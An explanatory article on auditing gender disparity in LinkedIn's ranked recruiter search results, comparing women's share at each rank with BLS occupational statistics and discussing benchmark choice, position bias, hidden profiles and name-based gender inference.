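# Measuring gender disparity in ranked candidate lists against occupational labour statistics

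## What is measured, and in what kind of system

Many recruiters find candidates by searching a database of professional profiles. Software ranks the profiles that match the search, and the recruiter reads down from the top. One way to check the ranked list for gender disparity is to compare the percentage of women near the top with the percentage of women in the occupation, according to official labour statistics.

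A recruiter in New York who types "civil engineer" into LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters sees 25 names on the first page. An auditor runs the same search, works out which candidates are women, and compares the share of women among the 25 with the share among working civil engineers. In the United States, the occupational figure comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a household survey that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to publish the share of women in each occupation.

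Suppose women make up 20 per cent of an occupation according to labour statistics, and 3 of the 25 names in a ranked candidate list belong to women. The 20 per cent is the benchmark. The deviation at k is the benchmark minus women's share of the top k, the first k candidates in the list. Here women's share of the top 25 is 12 per cent, so the deviation at 25 is 8 percentage points. A positive deviation means that women hold fewer places than the benchmark would give them. The auditor calculates the deviation at every rank and plots the results as a deviation curve, because a single cut-off doesn't show where women are placed within the list. If the three women were at ranks 23, 24 and 25, the deviation would be 8 points at rank 25 but 20 points at rank 20.

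In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on LinkedIn's actual tool without the company's permission or knowledge. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates across 78 queries, including "civil engineer", and inferred gender from first names. In many of the queries, women's share of the early ranks was below the benchmark, and the gap narrowed further down the list.

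### How a search turns into a ranked list

LinkedIn's engineers have published a fair amount about how the tool works, though much of it dates from 2018 and 2019. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a recruiter who wants a software engineer with a background in machine learning. The software converts the recruiter's query into a standard job title and a standard skill, adds any filters the recruiter has chosen, such as location or industry, and fetches the profiles that match. In 2018 this step narrowed more than 500 million members to a few thousand, called the retrieved pool. The filters are strict, so a person whose profile lacks the right title or skill never enters the pool, however good an engineer she is. If women in some occupation tended to describe the same work under a different title,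 the pool would contain too few of them even before scoring.

A machine-learned model then scores everyone in the pool by combining an estimate of how well the person fits the position with an estimate of how likely they are to respond to the recruiter's message. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the model would ideally predict whether a candidate receives and accepts a job offer. Because data on offers may be missing or late, it instead predicts whether the recruiter sends a message and the candidate replies positively.

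This choice affects any comparison with labour statistics because the CPS counts everyone who works as a civil engineer, including those who are content in their jobs and ignore recruiters, while the score ranks those people lower. The training data come from logs of what recruiters did with earlier search results, so if recruiters messaged men more readily than equally suitable women, that bias could also affect the scores. Whether it did is hard to determine from outside the company.

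The simplest system would now show the candidates in order of score, but LinkedIn added a re-ranking step. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how software reorders the scored list so that each group's share follows a target at every rank. LinkedIn rolled this out to all users of its Recruiter product worldwide. According to Behzad and colleagues, the target is the gender mix of the retrieved pool, so a list could follow its target perfectly and still differ greatly from the labour statistics. The tool then displays 25 candidates to a page by default, and the recruiter can open a profile, bookmark it, save it to a hiring project or send a message.

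Some of this has probably changed, as Behzad and colleagues say of their own description of the pipeline, which relies on the published papers. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design for the site's general people search and job search, but does not cover the recruiters' tool. In the newer design, the software retrieves profiles by closeness of meaning instead of shared keywords, and a small language model then reorders the top 250. The engineers also call this reranking, but it concerns relevance and expected engagement, not group shares. The recruiters' tool has changed too, and one addition is an AI-assisted search that can loosen a recruiter's criteria. When a search came back empty, the testers in *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) clicked its "enhance" option up to three times, and each click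 widened the pool by admitting related job titles and skills or by relaxing the requirements on location and experience. At the end of September 2026 LinkedIn launched Hiring Assistant 2, a new version of its AI agent for recruiters, and *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported improvements in how it matches candidates to jobs.

None of this invalidates the measurement, which needs only an ordered list and a gender label for each person on it. But the results describe the ranking system only as it was between December 2024 and May 2025, when the auditors ran their searches.

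### Why the early ranks matter

A gap at rank 25 does more harm than an equal gap at rank 500, because people pay more attention to the top of a list. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, define position bias as the tendency to interact with items at the top of a list more than with items lower down, regardless of their relevance. It is hard to separate this effect from relevance because an ordinary list is supposed to put the best items first, and those would attract more clicks even from a reader who considered every item equally carefully.

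Shuffling the lists makes it possible to measure position bias. Collins and colleagues randomised the order of some lists in a system that recommended related articles to users of a digital library. They calculated that, without position bias, users would have clicked the top recommendation 0.123 per cent of the time. Users actually clicked it 0.189 per cent of the time, about one and a half times as often.

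A case nearer to hiring comes from an online marketplace where customers look for professionals to contact. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports a large position bias when the company randomised its rankings. The bias was still much smaller than the company's earlier estimates from unrandomised data, which had not separated the effect of position from the quality of the professionals. The position-bias curve fell most steeply near the top, was almost flat between positions 11 and 19, and rose slightly at the last place on the first page, so page breaks seem to have an effect of their own. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that users of a platform for short-term work were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth item as a favourite than the first. Nobody had randomised the order,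 so this figure may have the same problem as the marketplace's earlier estimates, and the paper itself warns against reading it as a causal effect.

Part of the explanation is that users concentrate on the first few entries of a vertical list, as found in eye-tracking studies that *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023) cites. Users also tend to take a high position as a sign of quality, and Behzad and colleagues expect recruiters to do the same with candidates.

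Evidence on professional screeners is thinner. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, worked with the human resources department of a large European company. Its screeners aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. They sometimes went through the whole pool and sometimes only part of it, and they mostly looked for people who met the basic requirements rather than for the very best. Based on this, the paper models a screener who goes down the list, accepts each person who meets a minimum standard, and stops once there are enough. If there is one place and two candidates meet the standard, the one listed first gets it, not through prejudice or carelessness but because the screener stops before reading the other profile.

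At a minute per candidate, reading a page of 25 takes 25 minutes. The cheaper version of LinkedIn's tool, which the auditors used, shows at most 1,000 candidates per search. Reading them all would take almost 17 hours, so few recruiters can be doing that. However, the European screeners went through applicants in an order they had chosen themselves, such as by surname, and none of these studies observed recruiters using LinkedIn. It seems safe to assume that attention falls further down the list, but any estimate of how steeply it falls on LinkedIn is a guess.

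### Where the method comes from

The comparison with labour statistics and the rank-by-rank check have separate histories, both older than the audit.

The comparison with labour statistics began with image search. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the share of women in the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations with the BLS figure. The study started from 535 occupations and dropped those without an obvious search term, and later those whose pictures were hard to label. A search for "dishwasher", for example, mostly returned machines. For an occupation that was half women, the study's model predicted about 45 per cent women in the images. The gap was much larger for some occupations. The University of Washington's summary of the study, *Who's a CEO?* (2015), reports that women were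 11 per cent of the chief executives pictured, compared with 27 per cent of those in the job. Women were overrepresented in pictures of telemarketers, at 64 per cent compared with 50 per cent in the job. For nearly half of the occupations, the two figures were within five points of each other.

Kay and colleagues treated the 100 images as a set, so their count was the same whether the women came first or last. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, proposed a measure that depends on order. One of their illustrations is a list of five men followed by five women, which is balanced as a set even though every man ranks above every woman. They compute a group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on, compare each with the group's share of the whole list, and add up the differences, with more weight on the early ones. A gap in the top 10 counts twice as much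 as the same gap in the top 100. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, credits them with the first formal treatment of fairness that takes rank into account. Their total gives the same penalty whether the early ranks have too few women or too many, whereas a deviation curve keeps the sign of the difference.

Yang and Stoyanovich took their benchmark from the list itself. In 2019, Geyik and colleagues at LinkedIn allowed other benchmarks. They compared a group's share of the top k candidates with a desired share, which could come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. They called the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares skew at k. If the baseline population is everyone who works in the occupation, this becomes a comparison with occupational labour statistics. Behzad and colleagues used BLS shares as the baseline for their general job-title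 searches, where they could not see the whole retrieved pool. Researchers have since proposed other measures, such as how much a candidate's rank changes when someone repeats the search. Top-k shares remain useful to an outside auditor because they require little information.

### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a difference in shares, and calling it discrimination makes a claim about how it arises. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating people differently because of their gender, from indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral-looking rule that puts one gender at a disadvantage without good justification. Hiring software discriminates directly when it takes gender as an explicit input and one gender loses out as a result. Deleting gender from the profiles does not solve the problem, because other details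 can carry the same information. For example, a recruitment tool that Amazon has since retired marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

The deviation at k measures disparity only, so the gap of 8 points for 3 women among 25 civil engineers could have any of several causes. The ranker may have scored women below men with the same record, which would be different treatment. New York may have a smaller share of women among its civil engineers than the country as a whole, or fewer of those women may use LinkedIn. The shortfall may also be luck, since two more women would close it. Or the women in the pool may answer recruiters' messages less often, and the score may reflect that. This last case is the contentious one, because the rule is neutral on its face and people would have to argue about whether it is justified. Similarly, Kay and colleagues observed that a search engine that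 favours no group, built by people with no particular bias, can still reproduce the disparities in its source material.

A list that matches the benchmark may also come from a biased ranker. If the women in the pool were better qualified than the men on average, the ranker might be placing women too low even though the deviation curve was flat at zero. Re-ranking, which deliberately takes gender as an input, can bring the shares into line with the benchmark while leaving the underlying scores as skewed as before. Yang and Stoyanovich distinguish group fairness, which concerns shares, from individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a human screener who becomes tired and inconsistent while working down the list, and found that the screener could meet a quota for the protected group and still judge similar candidates differently.

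A more direct test of treatment would submit pairs of profiles that differ only in gender and compare their ranks. Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles for controlled experiments on the ranking, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them.

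## Choosing the benchmark

An auditor has to choose a benchmark, written p*, before calculating any deviation. For their general searches, Behzad and colleagues took 40 job titles from the BLS's list of occupations so that each would have a published figure, and they tried to include at least one title from every major category. Using published figures makes the comparison easy to set up, but each figure depends on choices about whom to count, where and when.

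### What the BLS figure counts

The benchmark is Table 11 of the Current Population Survey (CPS) annual averages, which gives the percentage of women in each occupation. It is in the same file as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex*. The table covers employed people aged 16 and over nationwide, 163.5 million in 2025. Someone with two jobs counts once, under their main job, according to the Bureau's *Technical Documentation*. People who are out of work are excluded, whatever their training.

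These are the 2025 figures for eight of the titles in the audit:

| Search title | Line in Table 11 | Employed | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction manager | Construction managers | 1,199,000 | 8.5 |
| Software developer | Software developers | 2,254,000 | 20.3 |
| Civil engineer | Civil engineers | 525,000 | 21.8 |
| Architect | Architects, except landscape and naval | 254,000 | 29.8 |
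| Chief executive | Chief executives | 1,802,000 | 33.0 |
| Editor | Editors | 113,000 | 63.2 |
| Human resources manager | Human resources managers | 314,000 | 79.6 |
| Interior designer | Interior designers | 125,000 | 82.8 |

All of these are estimates from a sample. The survey contacts about 60,000 households a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from interviewing one sample of people and not another. For a group of y people of whom p per cent are women, the BLS approximates it as

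se = f × √[ ((α + βy) / y) × p × (100 − p) ]

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes tables of α, β and f for different kinds of estimate, where f adjusts for averaging over a quarter or a year. The BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives the example of a month in which 27 million of 156 million employed people work part-time, or 17.3 per cent, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. Occupations are far smaller groups, so their standard errors are much larger.

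A rough calculation for civil engineers gives an idea of how much larger. The United States has about 130 million households, so the survey contacts roughly one in 2,200 each month, and a month's sample would include about 240 of the 525,000 civil engineers. If they were a simple random sample, the standard error on 21.8 per cent would be 2.7 points. Averaging over a year reduces the error, but by less than twelve independent samples would, because interviewers return to the same households for several months. A fair guess for the yearly figure's standard error is one to two points. A deviation of 8 points is far larger than that, but one of 2 points could come entirely from sampling error in the benchmark. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes ready-made standard errors in its database, but only for data from January 2026 onwards.

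When an occupation has fewer than 50,000 workers, the BLS prints a dash instead of a percentage. By the same rough calculation, a month's sample would include only about 23 people from an occupation of that size. Materials engineers, with 56,000 workers, are close to the cut-off. Telemarketers, whom Kay and colleagues included in their study of image search, now number 26,000, so they have no published percentage.

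Figures above the cut-off can also be unreliable. The 2025 estimates put women at 0.0 per cent of 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons, and at 100.0 per cent of 113,000 skincare specialists. Some women in the United States surely work as bricklayers, but the survey presumably reached almost none of them.

### Matching a search title to an occupation

The CPS assigns people to occupations based on what they or another household member tells an interviewer about their work. LinkedIn users write their own job titles, often with recruiters in mind. The two sources probably agree for "civil engineer", but other titles are harder to match.

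The line for "architect" in Table 11 covers people who design buildings, but the auditors searched by keyword, so "architect" could also bring up software architects and network architects. Women are only 8.0 per cent of computer network architects. If many network architects appeared, the list would seem short of women compared with the benchmark for building architects, even if the software had ranked the candidates fairly. "Editor" has a similar problem, because women are 63.2 per cent of editors but 30.6 per cent of the group that includes film and video editors.

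The BLS has no line for "mathematical scientist", another of the 40 titles. It lists mathematicians but withholds the percentage of women because the occupation has only 8,000 workers. Among the neighbouring lines, women are 32.8 per cent of statisticians, 41.8 per cent of "other mathematical science occupations" and 53.9 per cent of operations research analysts. An auditor could plausibly choose any of these three lines, so the benchmark could vary by 21 percentage points.

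The best protection is to choose the occupation code before looking at the results. The BLS publishes a file of job titles that each belong to a single code, and O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, lists alternative titles for each occupation. The auditor should then read a sample of the returned profiles and count how many of these people do the job. If a search covers two occupations, an average weighted by employment is better than picking one. For instance, women are 36.8 per cent of 66,000 web developers and 57.0 per cent of 69,000 web and digital interface designers, so the combined benchmark is 47.1 per cent.

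Some searches are too specific to match any occupational category in the CPS. Behzad and colleagues also built queries from real job adverts, including one for research scientists who had worked on generative AI agents or similar systems. For these queries, they used the retrieved pool as the benchmark instead.

### National or local figures

The auditors limited their general searches to the New York City metropolitan area but compared the results with national percentages. They acknowledge the mismatch and say in a footnote that they could not find detailed occupational demographics for the region. Such figures do exist, but each source has drawbacks.

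One source is the American Community Survey (ACS), for which the Census Bureau samples about 3.5 million addresses a year. Its yearly table of occupation by sex is available for states and large metropolitan areas, including New York, but it merges many occupations. It groups civil engineers under "engineers", software developers with programmers, and chief executives under "top executives". Nationally, women's share ranges from 10.1 per cent of electrical and electronics engineers to 24.9 per cent of chemical engineers, so a figure for all engineers is a poor substitute for one for civil engineers.

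The table includes margins of error, which can be very wide where the population is small. The 2024 edition for Alaska, reproduced on the data site ArcticStat, lists 556 women engineers (±367) and 3,176 men (±883). New York's far larger sample would narrow the margins, but the table would still not separate civil engineers from other engineers.

The Census Bureau's equal employment opportunity (EEO) tabulation comes closer to what the auditors wanted. *2014–2018 Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation* (Montalvo and Beckhusen, 2023) dates it to the 1970s, when US companies needed to compare their staff with the local labour force to comply with new anti-discrimination laws. Consultants built the first version from the 1970 census. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions on Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation* calls the current version the primary external benchmark for comparing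 an employer's workforce with its available labour market. According to the bureau, it gives the sex of workers in over 200 occupation categories for the nation, states, metropolitan areas, counties and smaller places.

An auditor can look up figures for New York State, but those for the metropolitan area may be missing because the Census Bureau suppresses some areas to protect people's privacy. After the first release, its analysts realised that the suppressed areas included some notable metropolitan areas, so they added simplified versions of the most popular tables with only percentages, which are enough for a benchmark. The auditor should still check whether New York is on the published list of suppressed areas and whether the occupation has its own line, since the Census Bureau cut the number of occupations by nearly half for this edition. Old downloads of the residence tables may also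 contain mismatched occupation codes, an error the Census Bureau flagged in 2021.

The benchmark can come from tables by residence or by workplace, and the choice matters in a region where so many people commute across state lines. LinkedIn's location filter uses the location in a person's profile, which is more likely to be their home area, so the residence tables are probably the better match.

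The main weakness of the tabulation is its age. It uses ACS responses from 2014 to 2018, six to eleven years before the audit's searches, though the Census Bureau still presented it as the current edition in August 2026. One remedy is to take the ratio of the local share to the national share from the tabulation and multiply a recent national figure by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women were 16.5 per cent of civil engineers in New York and 15 per cent nationally in the tabulation. The ratio is 1.1, and multiplying the 2025 national figure of 21.8 per cent by it gives a New York benchmark of 24.0 per cent. This assumes that the ratio has not changed since the tabulation, which may not be true.

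A better option, though more work, is the anonymised individual records that the Census Bureau releases from the ACS. These include detailed occupation codes and identify fairly small areas, so an auditor could count the women among New York's civil engineers directly and pool several years of data to make the estimate more stable. This would probably have given the auditors a usable local benchmark.

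Even a perfectly accurate New York figure would describe a somewhat different population from the one the auditors could search. Their LinkedIn subscription showed only people within three connections of the account holder, a group they estimate at about 4.5 million. If that network contained unusually many or few women engineers, the list would also reflect that.

The UK equivalent of Table 11 is the Office for National Statistics' table of employment by occupation and sex, which is based on the Labour Force Survey. The larger Annual Population Survey is better for regional figures. Eurostat publishes EU Labour Force Survey results by sex and occupation, but its public tables use broad groups, in which civil engineers are counted under "science and engineering professionals". Researchers can apply for more detailed records, and some national statistical offices publish finer tables.

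### People in the job or people who could take it

Table 11 describes the people who do a job now. A recruiter is looking for people who could do the job and might take it, and the two groups can differ in their share of women. For example, the table's figures for civil engineers exclude an engineer who has left work to look after children and one who now teaches mathematics, though both might welcome a message from a recruiter.

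Counting employed people is useful mainly for practical reasons, since anyone can check the public figure and neither the auditor nor LinkedIn can adjust it to suit an argument. But many searches specify more than an occupation, which is a reason to narrow the benchmark. The EEO tabulation divides detailed occupations by education and by age, so an auditor could restrict the benchmark to, say, civil engineers with a degree. Age matters for senior posts because, for example, half of all software developers are under 39, and a search for principal engineers draws mainly on the older half. If fewer women entered the field twenty years ago, women's share across all ages is too high a benchmark for that search. US courts face a similar problem when they decide which labour market is relevant to an employer.

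Narrowing the benchmark too far can hide a disparity. Suppose a recruiter requires ten years of unbroken experience, and this excludes more women than men. A benchmark with the same requirement would show no disparity, because the excluded women would be missing from both the candidate list and the benchmark. An auditor should therefore add a requirement to the benchmark only if the job really needs it, and should also report the result without it.

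The most useful way to narrow the benchmark would be to restrict it to LinkedIn's own members, since women in an occupation may use the site less than men do. Only LinkedIn can supply the data for this, and Behzad and colleagues ask it to publish the demographic make-up of its members by state or metropolitan area.

### Which year

The auditors used the BLS figures for 2024, the latest full year when they ran their searches in early 2025. The benchmark can change quite a lot from one year to the next. According to BLS counts, women were about 17.3 per cent of architecture and engineering workers in 2024 and 19.3 per cent in 2025. The same list, with 12 per cent women, would deviate from this benchmark by 5.3 points using the 2024 figure and 7.3 points using the 2025 figure.

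Part of such a change may be real and part may be sampling error. The 2025 figures also average only 11 months, because the federal government shutdown prevented data collection in October. The BLS therefore warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

Comparisons with 2026 will also need care, because every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updates the population totals it uses to weight the survey. According to the BLS, the January 2026 update brought large shifts in the demographic make-up of the population and notably affected labour force measures. Occupational categories also differ in data from before January 2020, when a new classification came into use, according to the BLS's *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

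The share of women in an occupation can change over a decade by as much as the disparities under study. Women were 27 per cent of chief executives when Kay and colleagues compared image results with labour statistics in 2015, and 33.0 per cent in 2025. An auditor should use statistics from the year of the searches or the last complete year before them, and also calculate the deviation with the neighbouring years. For small occupations, an average over three or more years is safer than any single year.

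### Alternatives to labour statistics

Labour statistics suit an auditor who wants to know whether the share of women recruiters see in a candidate list roughly matches the share of women in the occupation. This comparison reflects everything that shapes the list, from who joins LinkedIn to how the software orders the results. An auditor with a narrower or more ambitious question needs a different benchmark.

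To find out whether the ordering itself pushes women down, the auditor should compare the top k with the retrieved pool. Women's national share and their use of LinkedIn no longer matter, because everyone in the comparison has already matched the search. The gender labels on both sides also come from the same method, so some labelling errors may cancel out. Seeing the whole pool is difficult, however, and the auditors refined their detailed queries by hand to stay within their subscription's limit of 1,000 candidates. This benchmark also misses any disadvantage that arises earlier, for example when strict filters keep out women who describe their work differently.

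When the pool is too large to see in full, the auditor can use women's share of the first 200 candidates as the benchmark. Behzad and colleagues did this for their general searches as a check on the BLS comparison. This benchmark shows whether women are ranked lower within those eight pages, but it leaves out women whom the software placed at rank 201 or below. The deviation at rank 200 is always zero, because the auditor is comparing the 200 candidates with themselves.

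The gaps in the audit were markedly larger with BLS percentages as the benchmark than with the top 200. Changing the benchmark only moves the whole deviation curve up or down, so the two versions were bound to have the same shape. The parallel patterns that reassured the auditors are therefore weaker support than they seem. Agreement on whether women are above or below the benchmark would be more informative. With the BLS figures, women were under-represented in the early ranks for software developer, civil engineer and construction manager, while men were under-represented for human resources manager and interior designer.

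Applicants are the natural benchmark for software that ranks job applications, because the employer can check whether women who applied appear near the top as often as men who applied. In a recruiter's search nobody has applied, so the nearest equivalent is the pool of candidates the search retrieves. Outside auditors usually don't have the applicant figures that employers have. A comparison with applicants also won't reveal whether the wording of an advert discouraged women from applying.

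Comparing the list with qualified candidates comes closest to what most people mean by a fair ranking, one where women appear as often as their ability to do the job would justify. It is also the hardest benchmark to obtain, because someone has to decide who is qualified without relying on the ranking system's own scores, which are what the auditor is trying to check. The register of licence holders would be a reasonable start for a licensed occupation such as pharmacist. For other occupations, experienced recruiters could rate a random sample of the pool with names and photographs removed, but this would be slow and expensive, and their ratings could also be biased.

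The simplest alternative is an equal split, with p* set at 50 per cent for every occupation. It suits an employer that is committed to balanced shortlists and wants to know how far a list falls short. It is nearly useless for testing the ranking software, however. If lists exactly matched the national workforce, a list of construction managers would under-represent women by 41.5 points against this benchmark, and a list of interior designers would over-represent them by 32.8 points. Both deviations reflect how unevenly men and women are spread across occupations, which the software did not cause.

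### One list, three benchmarks

Suppose a search for civil engineers returns 900 people, of whom 126 (14 per cent) are women, and women hold 5 of the first 25 places (20 per cent). The search results are invented, but the labour figure is the BLS's for 2025.

| Benchmark | Women's share (%) | Places out of 25 | Deviation at 25 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed civil engineers | 21.8 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
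| Retrieved pool | 14.0 | 3.5 | −6.0 |
| Equal split | 50.0 | 12.5 | 30.0 |

The list is about right when measured against the national figure, because women are only half a place short, which is less than one candidate. Women are over-represented near the top compared with the retrieved pool, and more than seven places short of an equal split.

These verdicts are compatible. Women are scarcer in the pool than in the occupation, so something reduced their share before the ordering began, possibly the search terms, the use of LinkedIn or the New York labour market. Women then made up a larger share of the first 25 places than of the whole pool, perhaps because of re-ranking, their scores or luck. An auditor who had only the national figure would see a deviation of 1.8 points and might conclude that neither change had occurred.

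## Collecting the lists and labelling gender

After choosing a benchmark, the auditor needs the ranked lists and a gender label for each person on them. Behzad and colleagues collected their lists through an ordinary paid account. A script entered each query in the search box and copied the candidate cards from the results pages. It never opened a profile, because LinkedIn uses a recruiter's clicks to adjust later rankings and opening profiles could have changed the lists being measured.

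### Broad and narrow searches

In the broad searches, the script copied the first 200 candidates for each of the 40 BLS job titles on five consecutive days. It could process only eight titles a day, so a full round took at least 25 days. The auditors ran one round from 30 December 2024 to 28 January 2025 and another from 12 February to 28 March. In the second round, the script also expanded the cards to copy each candidate's full work history and skills. The published analysis of the broad searches uses data from the second round.

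Because 200 ranks are only the top of a longer list, the auditors needed narrower searches to collect whole pools. They picked job adverts at random from LinkedIn and used an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, to turn each advert's requirements into a query. One query was for a graphic or visual designer who knows Photoshop, Illustrator or InDesign, has worked on packaging, print or marketing materials, and has some link to Nintendo or interactive entertainment. The auditors then narrowed the queries by hand to fit the account's limit of 1,000 results, but the designer query and one for creative directors still reached exactly 1,000, so some candidates may be missing from those two pools.

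There are 38 of these narrow queries, with pools of about 70 to 1,000 people. The auditors ran 30 of them in the spring of 2025 and added eight in May. Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that real recruiters may search for different things and often refine a search after seeing the first results, which a fixed query can't reproduce.

Repeating a search over several days shows whether the same people stay near the top. The repeated lists add less evidence about the gender gap than lists of different candidates would, because many of the same people appear each day.

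Anyone repeating the study should allow more time than the published dates suggest. Behzad and colleagues date the first 30 narrow queries to between 30 March and 2 April, but they also report running 15 of these queries on five consecutive days, which would not fit in those four days. The 30 lists contain about 14,500 visible profiles, and one account can view at most 2,000 candidates a day, so reading each list once would take eight days.

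### What the account shows

The auditors used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month after a free trial. Few independent researchers could get the full Recruiter product, which LinkedIn sells only to well-established companies, after a meeting with a representative, for many thousands of dollars per recruiter per year.

The auditors estimated that 4.5 million people were within the account's limit of three connections, assuming that everyone has about 200 connections and that their networks overlap somewhat. LinkedIn put the US average at 109 in 2016, and the same calculation with that figure gives about 725,000. The account also doesn't show who has marked themselves as open to work, so an auditor can't check whether the people near the top are simply the ones looking for a job.

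People outside the network still take up ranks in the results, but their cards show "LinkedIn Member" instead of a name. The auditor cannot label the gender of these missing candidates. Among the first 200 results, there were none for software developers, 4 for civil engineers, 39 for pharmacists, 93 for retail salespeople and 125 for carpenters. The numbers probably differ because the account belonged to a university researcher, whose contacts are more likely to lead to programmers than to carpenters.

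Behzad and colleagues therefore left out any query with more than 15 per cent of its candidates missing. This removed eight of the first 30 narrow queries, including one for health-insurance eligibility administrators in which 541 of 993 people were hidden. For skew at k, which is more sensitive to errors in the pool's gender mix, they set the limit at about 1 per cent. Only 12 narrow queries met it, including the eight that the auditors had added in May for this reason. They describe the two thresholds as a balance between data quality and keeping enough queries.

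In the first-day counts, nine of the 40 broad searches have more than 15 per cent missing. The auditors' charts still include two of the nine, database administrators (22 per cent) and mathematical scientists (16 per cent), perhaps because the counts and the charts come from different rounds. The charts omit the other seven, which are carpenters, retail salespeople, pharmacists, chiropractors, special education teachers, translators and tax preparers. The occupations left in the charts are mostly office and engineering jobs, so the audit is weak evidence about how LinkedIn ranks people in trades, shops, schools or health care.

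### What missing candidates do to the arithmetic

Suppose the top k contains w women, m men and u missing candidates, so that w + m + u = k. If the auditor divides by k, the two deviations are

women: p* − w/k

men: (1 − p*) − m/k

and their sum is 1 − (w + m)/k, which equals u/k. With nobody missing, the sum is zero, because a place that women lose is a place that men gain. With missing candidates, the deviations add up to the missing share, and both groups can look under-represented at once.

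For example, a first page of 25 candidates might have 4 women, 16 men and 5 hidden profiles, against a benchmark of 20 per cent women and 80 per cent men. Dividing by 25 gives 16 per cent women and 64 per cent men. Women then appear to be 4 points short and men 16 points short. The total of 20 points equals the share of hidden profiles.

Dividing by w + m, the number of people with a gender label, fixes this. Women are then 4 out of 20, which matches the benchmark, so both deviations are zero. The denominator should also exclude candidates whose profile is visible but whose gender the auditor can't determine. When plotting the curve, the auditor should keep everyone's original rank, because a recruiter scrolls past the hidden cards too.

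Behzad and colleagues skipped hidden profiles when collecting the data, and their published formula divides by k. Anyone reusing the data should check whether k still counts the hidden profiles by adding the two deviations at a few ranks. If the sum is above zero, k includes them.

Dividing by w + m assumes that the hidden people have the same gender mix as the visible ones nearby. They may not, because the account holder's network determines who is hidden, and a network with unusually many men could hide more of the women. The auditor can test how much this matters by calculating women's share of the whole list twice, counting all the hidden people first as men and then as women. In the example, the share could be anywhere from 16 to 36 per cent. The range is always as wide as the missing share, so it spans 15 percentage points for a query at the 15 per cent threshold and 1 point for a query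 at the 1 per cent threshold.

The doubt can be much greater near the top of the list, because the thresholds apply to the list as a whole. Only four of the civil engineers (2 per cent) were missing, but if all four were among the first 25, the range at rank 25 would be 16 percentage points wide. The auditor should therefore calculate the range at every rank.

Behzad and colleagues argue that even if many of the hidden candidates were women, they would not balance the list in practice, because a recruiter using Recruiter Lite can't view or contact them. This is a good argument about what such a recruiter sees, but it is less convincing as a defence of conclusions about the ranking software, which ranked the hidden candidates along with everyone else. If re-ranking spaced women evenly through the complete list, removing the hidden candidates could make the spacing look uneven.

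### Gender from first names

To infer gender, the auditors looked up each first name in the Social Security Administration's national data, which counts how often each name has been given to girls and boys in the United States, and assigned the more frequent gender. If the name wasn't there, they used the free versions of two commercial services, GenderAPI and Genderize. About 600 of the roughly 26,000 candidates, or 2.3 per cent, remained unlabelled.

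To check the labels, two of the auditors classified 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and, where available, photographs. They agreed with the automatic labels 95 per cent of the time, which suggests an error rate of about 5 per cent. However, they also saw the names and may have made some of the same mistakes. They used the hand labels only to measure accuracy, so the published deviations include the labelling errors.

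The 5 per cent is an average, and other tests suggest that errors differ by gender and by the origin of the name. *Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) tested several tools on 32,968 cancer-trial authors. The tool based on Social Security data could not label 12.5 per cent of them. Of the rest, it labelled 2.6 per cent of men as women and 1 per cent of women as men. Genderize left far fewer people unlabelled but erred in the opposite direction, labelling 3.2 per cent of women as men and 1.9 per cent of men as women. The test may overstate the accuracy of all the tools, because the researchers settled some of the "true" genders by treating names such as John and Rebecca as obvious.

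*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) avoided this circularity by using 11,999 marathon finishers who had reported their own gender. Genderize labelled 9.4 per cent of the women as men and 6.3 per cent of the men as women. It failed for 17.3 per cent of runners from Asia and 2.4 per cent of those from Europe. Many Chinese given names are used for both men and women, and names written differently in Chinese characters can be spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

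If candidates with Chinese names are more common in searches for software developers than in searches for paralegals, the error rate will differ between those lists. An auditor should therefore hand-label a sample from each query, or at least from each type of occupation, and calculate the error rates for women and men separately.

Leaving doubtful names unlabelled solves only part of the problem. NamSor, another service in Sebo and colleagues' test, mislabelled 4.8 per cent of runners. When the researchers accepted only answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, the error rate among the labelled runners fell to 1.1 per cent, but more than a fifth of all runners were either unlabelled or mislabelled. A strict cut-off therefore reduces labelling errors but leaves out more candidates, many of them probably people with Asian names.

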